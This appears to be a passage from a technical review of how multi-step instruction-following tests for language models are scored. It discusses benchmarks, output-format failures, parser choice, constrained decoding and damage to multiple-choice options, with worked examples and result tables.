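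Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *The SIFo Benchmark*, object that success at one step of a translate-then-answer task need not depend on success at the other. The same is true of repeat-then-answer tasks. Their benchmark has 800 items, each with two to six steps in a single prompt, and each step uses the result of the one before. In one task, the model inserts, replaces and deletes words in a short passage. In another, it answers a question about a passage, changes the fact it has just found, and answers a question about the changed passage. A third task consists of arithmetic problems divided into steps, and the fourth consists of sequences of commands that are valid only under certain security rules.

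Four measures describe the results. Suppose a model gets only steps 1, 2 and 4 of a five-step item right.

- Sample-level accuracy is the share of items with every step correct, so this item counts as 0.
- Instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual steps that are correct, here 3 out of 5.
- Instruction-following depth is the number of correct steps before the first error, here 2.
- Step-level accuracy is calculated over all items for each position in the sequence, and shows where performance starts to fall.

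Claude 3 Opus completed 92.5% of the arithmetic items but only 43.5% of the question-answering items and 34.0% of the word-editing items. The question-answering items had four or six steps, and it got 70.3% of the individual steps right, averaging 2.65 correct steps before its first error. GPT-4's results were similar. Some errors came from mixing up instructions. When the first instruction was to delete the word "the", Llama-3-70B-Instruct also deleted "film", which appeared only in the second instruction.

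To save effort, Chen and colleagues calculate sample-level accuracy from the final step alone, reasoning that it can only be right if the earlier steps were. Their results cast doubt on this. Llama-3-70B-Instruct had a sample-level accuracy of 18% on word editing, where every item has at least three steps. If it had completed every step of the items counted as correct, its average depth would be at least 0.54 (18% of 3), but the reported depth is 0.40. Some correct final texts must have followed a step that the program marked as wrong or missing. This error is even more likely in a two-step test where the model can see the original question, so the following rate has to be calculated from the whole response.

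### Several instructions at once

Models may drop a step because they have too many instructions to keep track of. Harada and colleagues tested how performance changes with the number of instructions, using 216 writing tasks from an earlier benchmark. They added between one and ten compatible instructions to each task, such as a word limit, a ban on commas or a required number of bullet points. A program checked the results.

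| Model | All instructions obeyed: 1 given | 2 given | 5 given | 10 given | Average per instruction, 10 given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 85% | 57% | 21% | 85% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 90% | 72% | 48% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95% | 83% | 40% | 2% | 75% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 100% | 96% | 90% | 78% | 98% |

Much of the decline occurs because the chances of failing each instruction compound. If GPT-4o obeyed each instruction 94% of the time regardless of the others, it would obey all ten in about 54% of responses (0.94¹⁰). It actually obeyed all ten in 21%, because each instruction also became harder to follow alongside the others. With ten instructions, GPT-4o obeyed each one 85% of the time, which would predict full compliance in 20% of responses. With two instructions, the extra difficulty was small, and GPT-4o obeyed both in 85% of responses, compared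 with a predicted 88%.

The reasoning models did better than comparable models that answer directly. DeepSeek-R1 followed all ten instructions in 38% of responses and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%. Harada and colleagues note that R1's written reasoning goes through the instructions one by one, which may keep a model from omitting a step.

Kutomanov (2026) objects in *Instruction Capacity* that such tests confuse the number of instructions with the difficulty of the combined task, because all the instructions apply to the same text. For example, in a second experiment by Harada and colleagues, on Python programming, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept its lines under 80 characters in 97% of programs when that was the only style rule, but in only 2% when there were five others. We cannot tell from the data how much of this drop is due to a limit of the model and how much to the difficulty of the combined task.

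Kutomanov's own test avoids this overlap. The model rewrites a stream of random nouns according to a list of rules such as "lake -> stone", and no rule affects any other. GPT-4o mini could handle 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. When every word in the text needed replacing, the limit was 18 or 19. Since a small model from 2024 could apply that many simple rules at once, the number of instructions alone is a poor explanation for failure on a two-step task.

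Neither study tested such a task directly. Their instructions all apply to a single output, whereas a model that summarises and then answers has to produce two outputs in order. Harada and colleagues note that their benchmarks leave out instructions such as "first summarize then analyze".

### When an added instruction harms the main task

A model can also carry out every instruction and do its main task worse as a result. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) reports that a formatting instruction lowered accuracy on MMLU by 6 to 10 points in every model tested, for example from 77.8% to 68.4% for a DeepSeek model. It also reports a fall from 93% to 27% for o4-mini on arithmetic, but this compares single problems with chains of three, so the formatting instruction explains only part of the drop.

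Some instructions make a task harder by ruling out the solution a model would have chosen. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, designed a measure called SustainScore to exclude this possibility. They give the model tasks without extra instructions and keep only those it solves. From each successful response they derive five constraints that the response already satisfies. A program extracts a length and a keyword, and Qwen3-32B describes the method, style and structure. The model then receives the same task with these constraints attached. In a manual check, 195 of 200 constraints matched the response they came from.

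Write M(x) for the model's response to task x, C for the constraints derived from that response, and J for a check that gives 1 if the response solves the task and 0 otherwise. Then

SustainScore = average of J(M(x + C)) over all tasks with J(M(x)) = 1

If a model solves 80 problems out of 100 at first, and 76 of those 80 with the constraints attached, its SustainScore is 95%.

| Model | Mathematics | Multi-hop questions | Code | Overall |
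|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7 | 85.0 | 92.6 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct | 97.8 | 83.2 | 84.7 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.3 | 83.6 | 50.8 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.2 | 69.8 | 55.6 | 70.8 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score of the 21 models but still lost 15% of its successes on multi-hop questions. In one failure, it had to add up the crabs owned by three people, under constraints that included writing at least 18 sentences and using a step-by-step layout. Claude correctly worked out that the three had 40, 36 and 46 crabs, but gave the total as 86 instead of 122.

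Failure to follow instructions does not fully explain the losses. In a separate experiment on mathematics, eight models had to use between 1 and 16 keywords from their own earlier solutions. They satisfied the keyword constraints about 94% of the time on average but solved only 84% of the problems. Most of the drop in accuracy came with the first five keywords.

SustainScore is biased downward, however. It covers only problems the model originally solved, so it counts right answers that become wrong but not wrong answers that become right. Even a harmless change to the prompt would probably push the score below 100. The length-matched control gives an idea of how much this matters. Qi and colleagues reworded the mathematics problems to match the length of the constrained versions, without adding any requirements, and gave them to six models. They describe the resulting drop as negligible,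 but the models kept an average of 94.6% of their successes on the longer wordings, compared with 89.4% with the constraints, so about half of the loss occurred without any constraints. The control did not cover multi-hop questions or Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it is unknown how much of Claude's 15% loss has the same cause.

The code results also need careful interpretation. In the programming experiment by Harada and colleagues, the share of programs that passed their tests stayed fairly stable as style instructions accumulated. The constraints may explain part of the difference. Qi and colleagues describe a case in which Gemini 2.5 Flash had to include the word "close" in a function or variable name. It added the word to the function name that the task had specified, so the program failed even though its logic was sound. The constraint allowed a safer choice, such as a variable name. This is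 a different kind of failure from Claude's faulty addition.

To look for a mechanism, Qi and colleagues measured attention, the weights that determine how strongly a model draws on each earlier token as it writes the next one. At each point in the response, they found the smallest set of tokens that together received half of the attention. Their score is the constraints' share of that set divided by the constraints' share of the whole context. If the constraints make up 20% of the context and 30% of the set, the score is 1.5. Across seven models, failed solutions to mathematics problems had higher scores than successful ones, and the gap widened towards the end of the response. This fits the idea that constraints draw attention away from the problem, but it is only a correlation. A model might instead attend more to the constraints because its solution has already gone wrong.

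The evidence is indirect for a two-step test, because asking for a summary adds a whole task rather than just a condition on the answer. Still, it means that a lower score after "summarise, then answer" does not prove the summary was bad, since the extra instruction may have caused some of the drop.

### Answering first and transforming the answer

*KCIF* (Murthy, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reverses the order of the steps. The model first works out the answer to a multiple-choice question and then follows an instruction that depends on it, such as printing the answer backwards, adding one to it if it is a number, or listing the incorrect options in order. The questions come from five existing benchmarks, and a program can calculate the one correct output for each. Two computer scientists who tried 75 of the instructions got 98.7% and 94.7% of them right, so the wording was clear enough for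 people.

GPT-4o scored 81% when it only had to give the letter of the correct option, and 4 points less when it had to print the option's text instead. With the further instructions, its score averaged 29 points below the original 81%, a relative loss of 36%. Among the other large models, the relative loss ranged from 37% for Qwen2.5-72B to 53% for Llama-3.1-70B. For some of the smallest models, it exceeded 80%.

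The program has all the options, so it can often identify which step failed. It compares each wrong output with the outputs that would result from choosing the wrong option, from ignoring or misapplying the instruction, or from both. Suppose option A is "doors", option B is "desks", B is correct, and the instruction is to print the answer in alternating capitals.

| Output | Classification |
|---|---|
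| DeSkS | Correct |
| DoOrS | Knowledge error |
| desks, or B | Instruction error |
| doors, or A | Both |

This method classified about 80% of the errors. The strongest models made fewer knowledge errors but still made many instruction errors. The method is harder to apply to a summarise-then-answer test, because a good summary can take many forms and no program can list them all.

Some of the transformations are hard on their own, so the drop in score doesn't show that combining two steps causes the failures. GPT-4o scored about 63% on an instruction to sort all the options alphabetically and join their last letters or digits, a task that requires no knowledge of the correct answer. Some of these failures may come from mistakes in the answer key, because in the example Murthy and colleagues print for this instruction, the expected output follows the original order of the options instead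 of alphabetical order.

Instructions that should have no effect give better evidence of interference. For example, when the correct answer is a phrase, a model told to write numbers as words only has to print the phrase. Irrelevant instructions like this lowered scores by 10% to 15% even in the strongest models, compared with a plain request for the answer's text.

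## Losing the required output format

A model can carry out both steps, choose the right answer and still score 0 because its reply is in the wrong format. Most tests use a program, called a parser, to find the answer in the reply. A strict parser accepts only the required format, while a lenient one searches the reply for anything that looks like an answer. The choice of parser affects a two-step test more than an ordinary one, because the first step adds text around the answer and may change the instruction that specifies the answer's format.

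### How the first step endangers the format

The correct answer to this item is B:

> A shop sells pens at three for £2. How much do 12 pens cost? A. £6 B. £8 C. £12 D. £24. Reply with the letter only.

Suppose the strict parser reads only the last line of a reply and accepts it only if it is a single letter from A to D. The lenient parser takes the first standalone capital A, B, C or D anywhere in the reply. The table shows four invented replies that each contain the right answer, with slashes marking line breaks.

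| What happened | Version | Reply | Strict score | Lenient score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The summary dropped the reply instruction | Two-call | Twelve pens cost £8. | 0 | 0 |
| The summary changed the instruction to "Choose the best option" | Two-call | The best option is B. | 0 | 1 |
| The prose of the summary carried over into the answer | One-prompt | Three pens cost £2, and the question is what 12 cost. / That is four lots of three, so the answer is B. | 0 | 1 |
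| The parser picked up a letter from the summary | One-prompt | A shop sells three pens for £2. What do 12 pens cost? / B | 1 | 0 |

The lenient parser misreads the last reply because it treats the article in "A shop" as an option label. If the correct answer had been A, the reply would have been scored as correct whatever the model wrote on its last line. A parser that takes the last letter instead would read this reply correctly but misread "B, because £6 is too low for A".

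Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, measured how much harder it is for a parser to extract an answer when other text precedes it. Eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters answered questions from a corrected version of MMLU, and four people identified the intended answers in a sample of 1,000 replies. When the prompt required a fixed form such as "Answer: C", a parser that searched for such patterns agreed almost perfectly with the human readers (a Cohen's kappa of 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). When the prompt asked for reasoning first, the parser's kappa fell to 0.84, although the human readers still agreed with each other at 0.97. The parser found no answer in 8.2% of the replies with reasoning, compared with 0.6% when the prompt fixed the form.

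The extra task can also make a model break a formatting rule it would otherwise follow. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* gave three models writing tasks with one formatting rule each, then added a second task to the same prompt. When the second task was to summarise a news article, compliance with the rule fell from 86.1% to 77.5% for o4-mini, from 89.3% to 78.9% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 88.9% to 86.8% for Llama-3.3-70B. When it was an arithmetic problem, the largest drops reached 50 points, including DeepSeek's on a rule to end with a given phrase and Llama's on a rule to write in JSON, a text format for exchanging data between programs. Compliance with bans on commas or particular words fell little. The individual figures are rough because each rule was tested with only six prompts.

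The paper attributes these failures to the model losing track of a rule that applies only at the end of a long reply, but ambiguity could explain some of them. A model that ends its essay with the required phrase and then solves the arithmetic problem fails the program's check, but it may have applied the rule only to the essay. "Reply with the letter only" is just as ambiguous in a one-prompt test because, taken literally, it forbids the summary. "Put the letter alone on the last line" avoids this conflict.

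Compliance rose to 90–100% when the prompt stated the rule under a prominent heading and ended with a reminder. But these prompts also left out the original writing task, so the models had one task instead of two, and the increase can't be attributed to the reminder alone.

Keeping the reply instruction in the intermediate text can also cause format errors. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used prompts that quoted a multiple-choice item ending with an instruction to answer A, B, C or D. Each prompt then asked how many of 100 readers who had seen only a short note about the passage would answer the item correctly. The permitted replies were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. In 118 of 120 prompts, Qwen3-4B's most likely first token was an answer letter. In a related set of 64 prompts, three Qwen3 models usually answered the quoted item first and then gave the forecast. Deleting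 the quoted instruction stopped them from starting with a letter. A model that has to copy a question together with its reply instruction might likewise answer the question before it finishes copying.

### Broken JSON after a paraphrase

*Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase* (Maiti and Chowdhury, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on format loss. Eight open models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters had to classify 4,000 short news items as World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech. The reply had to be a JSON object with fields for the category, a supporting passage of 5 to 10 words copied from the item, and a list of three shorter copied phrases. Each model ran a base prompt and three paraphrases of it, three times each.

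Their measures separate the form of a reply from its content:

- Extractable JSON is the share of replies from which a program can recover a valid JSON object, even if other text surrounds it.
- JSON only is the share of replies that contain the object and nothing else.
- Full validity is the share of replies that meet every requirement, including the exact copying and the word limits.
- Label agreement is the share of items that get the same category under the base prompt and a paraphrase. It counts a category that is readable in broken JSON.

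The table gives the results in percent for the two models whose format was most sensitive to the wording while their categories stayed largely stable.

| Model | Prompt | Extractable JSON | JSON only | Full validity | Label agreement with base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Base | 98.6 | 13.6 | 50.3 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Paraphrase 1 | 31.2 | 4.1 | 0.7 | 94.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Paraphrase 2 | 97.9 | 13.5 | 58.0 | 95.4 |
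| Qwen2.5-7B | Paraphrase 3 | 30.9 | 0.0 | 8.1 | 95.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | Base | 94.7 | 14.0 | 51.0 | – |
| Llama-3-8B | Paraphrase 1 | 14.8 | 2.4 | 8.8 | 82.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | Paraphrase 2 | 27.8 | 5.8 | 15.2 | 91.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | Paraphrase 3 | 96.0 | 13.2 | 44.7 | 93.9 |

Under the first paraphrase, Qwen put 94.1% of the items in the same category as before, but a program could recover JSON from fewer than a third of its replies. Randomness doesn't explain the drop, because Qwen produced extractable JSON in all three runs of the base prompt for 98.4% of items. Five of the other models had extractable JSON rates of 84.7% or higher under every wording. The exception was Olmo-3-7B, whose format and categories both varied a lot, even when it received the same prompt again.

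The choice of parser matters even without a paraphrase. A strict parser would reject 86% of Qwen's replies to the base prompt, while a lenient one could read nearly all of them. No model reached 16% on the strict measure under any prompt. Six models have similar base-prompt rates, between 12.9% and 15.2%, so the set-up may be partly responsible for the low rates, for example by letting models keep writing after closing the object. Maiti and Chowdhury don't describe the extra text.

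Replies could be at most 150 tokens long, and a reply that reaches the limit before closing its last bracket is invalid JSON. The limit is unlikely to be the main cause of Qwen's drop, because the required object is short and the base prompt had the same limit. In the one broken reply the paper prints, Qwen closes the object properly but leaves out the square brackets around the list of phrases. Some other replies may have reached the limit, particularly if a paraphrase led the model to write an introduction first. The paper doesn't report how many replies were cut off, so the limit's effect is unknown.

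The wording of the prompts may be another cause. The base prompt and the second paraphrase call the three phrases a "list" and ask for a "valid JSON object". The other two paraphrases use neither expression, and Qwen lost the required format on both. Qwen may have relied on those expressions, although a careful reader would understand what to produce without them. This explanation doesn't work for Llama-3-8B, which failed on the second paraphrase and did well on the third. If it is right for Qwen, a paraphrase in a two-step test can preserve the question but drop a word that the format depends on.

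### Rewording and one-word answers

A similar problem can affect much simpler formats. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, tested five compact models from 2025 on PARACONSIST, a benchmark of 900 prompts made up of 150 queries and five rewordings of each. Many of the prompts are closed-form, asking for a bare label or a single choice. After rewording, the models often replied in conversational prose instead, even at temperature zero. The type of task predicted this failure better than the choice of model did.

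Liu and Meng report that only about 22% of the closed-form replies to reworded prompts contained the correct label as a whole word, and that the other 78% or so fell outside the answer space. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because a reply of "A" when the correct answer is B lacks the correct label but has the right format. Unless the matching rule excluded such replies, the 78% includes wrong answers in the right format as well as replies that lost the format, so it is safest to treat it as an upper limit on format loss.

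Both this study and the JSON study tested small models in a single step, so they are only indirect evidence about two-step tests. In a two-call test, the damage could be greater because the model may delete the reply instruction altogether.

### A failure of the model or of the scoring?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from rigid scoring that misses correct answers. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates per benchmark. Under conventional scoring, the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another language model judged the answers, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points.

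This comparison is weaker evidence about strict parsers than it seems, because the conventional method did not parse written replies to multiple-choice questions. It compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the answer options. Much of the improvement may come from reading what the model wrote, whether strictly or leniently. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that when the two methods disagree, written answers are more robust to changes in the question than first-token probabilities. On mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues used a parser that recognises equivalent expressions, and it ranked models about as consistently across templates as the judge did.

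The template still affected whether Gemma-2 answered some questions correctly when people did the marking. They checked its answers to 50 questions from each of the three multiple-choice benchmarks under all 12 templates. Their verdict was the same under every template for 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions but only 52% of the harder GPQA Diamond questions.

Lenient scoring also introduces errors. Molfese and colleagues tested xFinder, a pair of language models trained to extract answers, on 1,000 replies that argued for several options at once and so should have been marked as having no valid answer. The larger xFinder model marked 10.9% of them that way, and the smaller one 0.9%. In another experiment, they gave xFinder deliberately ambiguous replies to ARC questions. Under one prompt, the larger model assigned an option to 67.6% of the replies, and 82.3% of its choices matched the answer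 key. No reply gave a clear answer, so the extractor was apparently answering the questions itself. In a two-step test, such an extractor could hide the damage done by a bad summary, especially if it can see the original question.

The right score depends on how the result will be used. A program that passes Qwen's reply to a database needs valid JSON, so a correct category inside a broken object may be useless. A study of whether Qwen can classify news, however, should give credit for that category. A two-step test of instruction following has reason to record separate scores for content and format.

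Stronger models appear to lose the format less often, at least when the prompt includes the format instruction. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications*, Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues (2026) asked models for summaries, answers and extracted data, first in free form and then in five structured formats. Their score is 100 minus the percentage of cases in which the change in format altered both a reply's content and its measured quality. GPT 5.2 scored between 90 and 92 for all five formats, close to the 93 it scored when the prompt did not change. Ministral 3 8B scored 92 for JSON but 58 for YAML, another data format, and Gemma 3 12B failed to produce valid XML.

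Moving parts of the prompt around, including the output instructions, lowered the average score of the 11 models from 94 to 76, although GPT 5.2 still scored 91. A summary can also move the output instructions, but if it drops them and the model can't see the original prompt, even the strongest model has to guess the required format.

### What constrained decoding can repair

Constrained decoding prevents format errors by blocking every token that would make the output invalid. Let p(t) be the model's probability for the next token t, and let V be the set of tokens that the format allows at that point. The software sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the rest:

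p′(t) = p(t) / Σₛ∈V p(s), for t in V

With suitable rules, this would have forced Qwen to write the missing square brackets. It would also keep conversational prose out of a reply that must be a single letter. It does not make the answer correct, and it cannot complete an object if the reply reaches its token limit first.

Suppose a summary has dropped the options from the pen question. A sensible model would ask for them, and might give the four letters a combined probability of only 2%, with 0.8% for A and 0.4% each for B, C and D. Rescaling these to total 100% gives A 40% and the others 20% each. The reply is now always valid, but it is only a guess, and the tester no longer sees the request that would have revealed the missing options.

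The experiment by Guo and colleagues is close to a real case of this. They read each forecast by rescaling the probabilities of the five permitted numbers, which is the same calculation used in constrained generation, although they did not generate constrained text. In the 120 prompts for Qwen3-4B, those numbers typically had a combined probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, because the model was about to write a letter. The rescaled forecasts looked normal. But in a larger set of 240 passages, the forecasts of three Qwen3 models were no better than chance at distinguishing readers who would answer correctly from those who would not, with an average AUC of 0.49. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance.) Starting the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the average AUC to 0.62.

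The rescaled result can still be useful when the permitted tokens have a low combined probability. Guo and colleagues also asked the Qwen3 models whether their own answers were true, and compared the probabilities of "True" and "False" at a point where the models were about to write something else. The comparison still separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.66 on MMLU and 0.86 on TriviaQA. A tester who uses constrained decoding can record the combined probability as a warning sign, but has to check the answers against the key to measure their accuracy.

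In the one-prompt version, the constraint must also allow the output of the first step. If the software allows only a letter from the first token onwards, the model cannot write a summary, so its following rate will be zero regardless of its ability. A JSON object with a summary field followed by an answer field avoids this problem.

Even asking for a format can affect the content of an answer. In a 2026 experiment, Parikh gave 44 models prompts with many acceptable answers, such as "Pick a word", with and without an instruction to reply only in JSON, which no software enforced. With the instruction, the share of models that gave the most common word rose from 41% to 64%. Because the prompts had no single correct answer, this does not show a loss of accuracy. But it is a reason to use the same output format for the untransformed question and the two-step task. Otherwise, a change in the answer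 could come from the format instead of the summary.

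## Losing or altering the answer options

The answer key of a multiple-choice item is usually a letter that refers to an option in the original list. If the first step drops, reorders or rewords the options, a model can choose correctly from the text it receives and still score 0, or it can score 1 on an item that has become easier. The risk is greatest in the two-call version, where the answering model may see only the altered list.

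### What can happen to a list of options

The correct answer to this item is C:

> Which planet in the solar system has the shortest day? A. Earth B. Mars C. Jupiter D. Saturn. Reply with the letter only.

The table shows what a first step could do to the options and how a competent model would probably score if it received only the intermediate text.

| Change | Options after the first step | Still answerable? | Does the key, C, still apply? | Exact match |
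|---|---|---|---|---|
| All options omitted | None | By name, but not by letter | No | 0 for "Jupiter", 1 for a lucky C |
| Wrong option dropped, labels kept | B. Mars C. Jupiter D. Saturn | Yes, and easier | Yes | 1 |
| Wrong option dropped, list relabelled | A. Mars B. Jupiter C. Saturn | Yes | No | 0 for the correct reply, B |
| Correct option dropped | A. Earth B. Mars D. Saturn | No | No | 0 |
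| Two options merged | A. Earth B. Mars C. Jupiter or Saturn | Only roughly | Yes | 1 |
| Texts reordered under the same labels | A. Saturn B. Jupiter C. Earth D. Mars | Yes | No | 0 for the correct reply, B |
| Label style changed | 1. Earth 2. Mars 3. Jupiter 4. Saturn | Yes | Only if 3 counts as C | 0 for "3" |
| Correct option reworded until it is wrong | C. The largest body in the solar system | Strictly no, because that is the Sun | No | 1 if the model guesses the intention |
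| Wrong option reworded until it is right | D. A gas giant | No single answer, because Jupiter is one too | Only in part | 1 for C, 0 for D |

When a wrong option disappears or two options merge, the model still scores 1 on exact match, so the score doesn't show the error. In most of the other cases the score is 0, and it looks as if the model didn't know the answer.

Some of this damage occurs in published benchmarks. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a Slovenian version of an MMLU item in which the options "Not wrong, Wrong" and "Not wrong, Not wrong" received the same translation. If either is the correct answer, a model can only guess between the two. Such errors may be uncommon when the translation is good. *Translating the Force Concept Inventory in the age of AI* (2025) reports on 19 physics questions that were translated,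 with their options, into each of 53 languages and back into English. Of the 1,007 answers to the resulting items, 17 were wrong, some because of changes to the question and others because of changes to the options.

### When a correct choice scores as wrong

Reordering is the hardest failure to detect. Suppose the question asks which planet has the shortest day, and the intermediate text lists the options as A. Saturn, B. Jupiter, C. Earth, D. Mars. A model that correctly chooses Jupiter replies B, but the program compares this with the original key, C, and scores it 0. A model that wrongly chooses Earth replies C and scores 1. Both replies are valid letters, so no format check will flag them.

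The effect on a benchmark score is easy to calculate. If the first step puts four options in random order, the letter C is equally likely to stand next to any of the four texts, so every model can expect to score 25% on those items, however much it knows. Let a be the model's true accuracy and r the share of items with a random new order. The measured accuracy is then

(1 − r)a + r/4

If a model's true accuracy is 90%, shuffling a tenth of the items lowers its measured accuracy to 83.5%, even though the model makes no additional mistakes.

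Choi could safely shuffle the options in RoParQ because the tester controlled the order. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) has the rewriting model shuffle the options and update the correct letter. That doesn't work in a two-step test, because the model would have to see the answer. Instead, the tester's program has to find each original option in the intermediate text, which is simple for exact copies but much harder for paraphrases. Reordering also changes the meaning of any option that refers to others, such as "Both A and B", and changing the answer key can't repair the item.

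Asking for both the letter and the option's text exposes the mismatch, since "B. Jupiter" is plainly a correct choice. It may lower accuracy slightly, as printing the text instead of the letter did for GPT-4o in the KCIF tests. This is especially useful in the one-prompt version, where both lists are visible and "B" alone could mean Jupiter in the new list or Mars in the original.

### What the options contribute

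Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, measured the effect of removing the answer options entirely. They gave twelve models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.6 Luna, 2,576 questions from three medical benchmarks. Each model answered every question once with the options and once without them. Claude Sonnet 5, which was not among the tested models, used a fixed rubric to judge the free-text answers against the correct ones. An independent expert agreed with 49 of 50 sampled verdicts, some of which came from another task.

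Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Individual models lost about 24 to 40 points, and MedGemma 4B and 27B, which are specialised for medicine, lost the most. The lead of each provider's larger model over its smaller one grew from 10.1 to 13.4 points.

Lucky guesses account for only about 6 points of the 31-point drop, since a model that knew 76.4% of the answers and guessed the rest from four options would score 82.3%. Some of the remainder comes from questions that have no single answer without their options. Nananukul and Kejriwal did not remove such questions, which can be numerous. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) filtered out MMLU-Pro questions that mention their options or end in mid-sentence, which left only 7,130 of 12,032. The 31-point drop is therefore a poor estimate of how much knowledge the models lacked, but a reasonable indication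 of how much accuracy a two-step test could lose if the summary omits the options.

Removing options can also improve performance. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) removed them from HiToM, a test of reasoning about what characters believe. The reasoning models improved substantially, while Qwen3-8B without reasoning fell from 55.7% to 51.0%. The paper attributes the reasoning models' gains to their no longer trying to justify the listed options instead of working through the story.

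Another way to study the options is to leave them visible but make them harder to rule out. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, call their method answer pooling. They take several questions about the same passage, put all the options in one list, and ask the model to match each question with its answer. With five four-option questions, the list has 20 entries. A model that recognises the right answer should do as well as before, provided that no other entry also fits the question. A model that reached its answer by ruling out three weak alternatives now has many more to rule out. The elimination credit is the difference:

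elimination credit = multiple-choice accuracy − pooled accuracy

With the longer list of options, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell 3 points on QuALITY, a benchmark of questions about long passages, from 95.5% to 92.3%, while Qwen2.5-7B fell 24 points, from 70.4% to 46.7%. When Eltahir and colleagues kept the list the same length but replaced the wrong options with answers to questions from other groups, all eleven text models scored at least as well as on ordinary multiple choice, so the length did not cause the drops. A first step that drops a wrong option would therefore probably help weak models more than strong ones and make the gap between them look smaller.

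In the same study, Eltahir and colleagues deleted the correct option from two of every five QuALITY questions and told the models that they could reply "none". Seven of the eight open-weight models still chose an option for 87% to 100% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 17% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Adding "none of these" to ordinary multiple-choice versions of the questions reduced the range across all models to between 10% and 56%, but ten of the eleven models then rejected more of the answerable questions. The models answered with little or no reasoning, so these rates may overstate the problem for models that reason first. Still, if a summary loses the correct option, a model is more likely to choose a wrong one than to report that the answer is missing.

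Intact options can also hide damage to the question. When Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models only the options and asked them to reconstruct the question, Qwen 3.7 Plus succeeded for 26.8% of the items, through memory, inference or both. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues trained a small model to pick answers without seeing the questions. It reached 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is about 10%. Reasoning may add little to this ability. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a step-by-step prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on legal questions from 73.8% to 80.5%. With only the options visible, accuracy rose from 34.3% to 38.8%, which could be random variation.

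### Changing the labels or the wording

Even a change of label style can have a very large effect on strict scores. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, Lim and Lim (2025) gave 20 instruction-tuned models MMLU questions with three kinds of labels and told them to reply with the label only. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Labels | Average of 20 models | A Llama 70B model | Phi-3 14B | Qwen 32B |
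|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 63.1 | 80.6 | 63.6 | 79.6 |
| A, B, C, D | 42.2 | 47.5 | 0.0 | 79.9 |
| I, II, III, IV | 32.6 | 8.4 | 0.0 | 78.7 |

The range for the Llama model is 72.2 points, although the questions and options were the same. Lim and Lim describe this as a failure to follow simple instructions, and the details suggest that much of the failure was in the form of the reply, not in knowledge. They accepted only an exact match with the label. On MMLU-Pro, 98.8% of replies used a permitted label when the labels were numbers. When the labels were letters, only 51.2% did, and many of the other replies were numerals. The models also ran at 4-bit precision, and the 70B models answered only about 700 questions, so the exact figures may differ for full-precision versions.

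A two-step test should record which labels the intermediate text uses. If a paraphrase changes the label C to 3, a program can convert the reply back to the original label, but it must first check the order of the options.

Lim and Lim also kept the option labels but deleted the text after them. Average accuracy was 23.3% with number labels and 13.9% with letter labels, the latter well below the 25% expected from guessing. A model given options with no text may score below chance, because it often fails to give an acceptable letter.

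Rewording the options has a subtler effect. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) scored models by the probability they assigned to each option's text. Replacing only the correct option with the paraphrase to which the model assigned the highest probability raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 54.4% to 68.2%. Rewording only the wrong options lowered accuracy by about 13 points. Since the researchers picked the most favourable wording each time, an ordinary paraphrase would probably have a smaller effect.

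Their proposed method, ParaEval, gives every option the same advantage. If aᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ is wording j of option i and q is the question, the option's score is

sᵢ = maxⱼ log P(aᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ | q)

and the model's answer is the option with the highest score. Under this rule, the same model scored 56.7%, close to its original result. Uneven rewording thus did far more to the score than rewording every option. A summary that shortens one option to a familiar term and leaves the others long could have a similar effect, but the evidence is indirect. Most of the models had no instruction tuning, and none had to write a reply.

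Careful rewording can preserve meaning. *Robustness assessment of large audio language models in multiple-choice evaluation* (2025) reports a manual check of 620 reworded questions and options, all of which kept their meaning. Some of the rewriting prompts included the correct answer as context, which a two-step test cannot provide. The small human check by Janeiro and colleagues found one failure. The question asked for two terms used to describe weather, and a paraphrase turned the option "wind direction and amount of erosion" into a description of both, so it no longer consisted of two terms.

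### Three ways to protect the options

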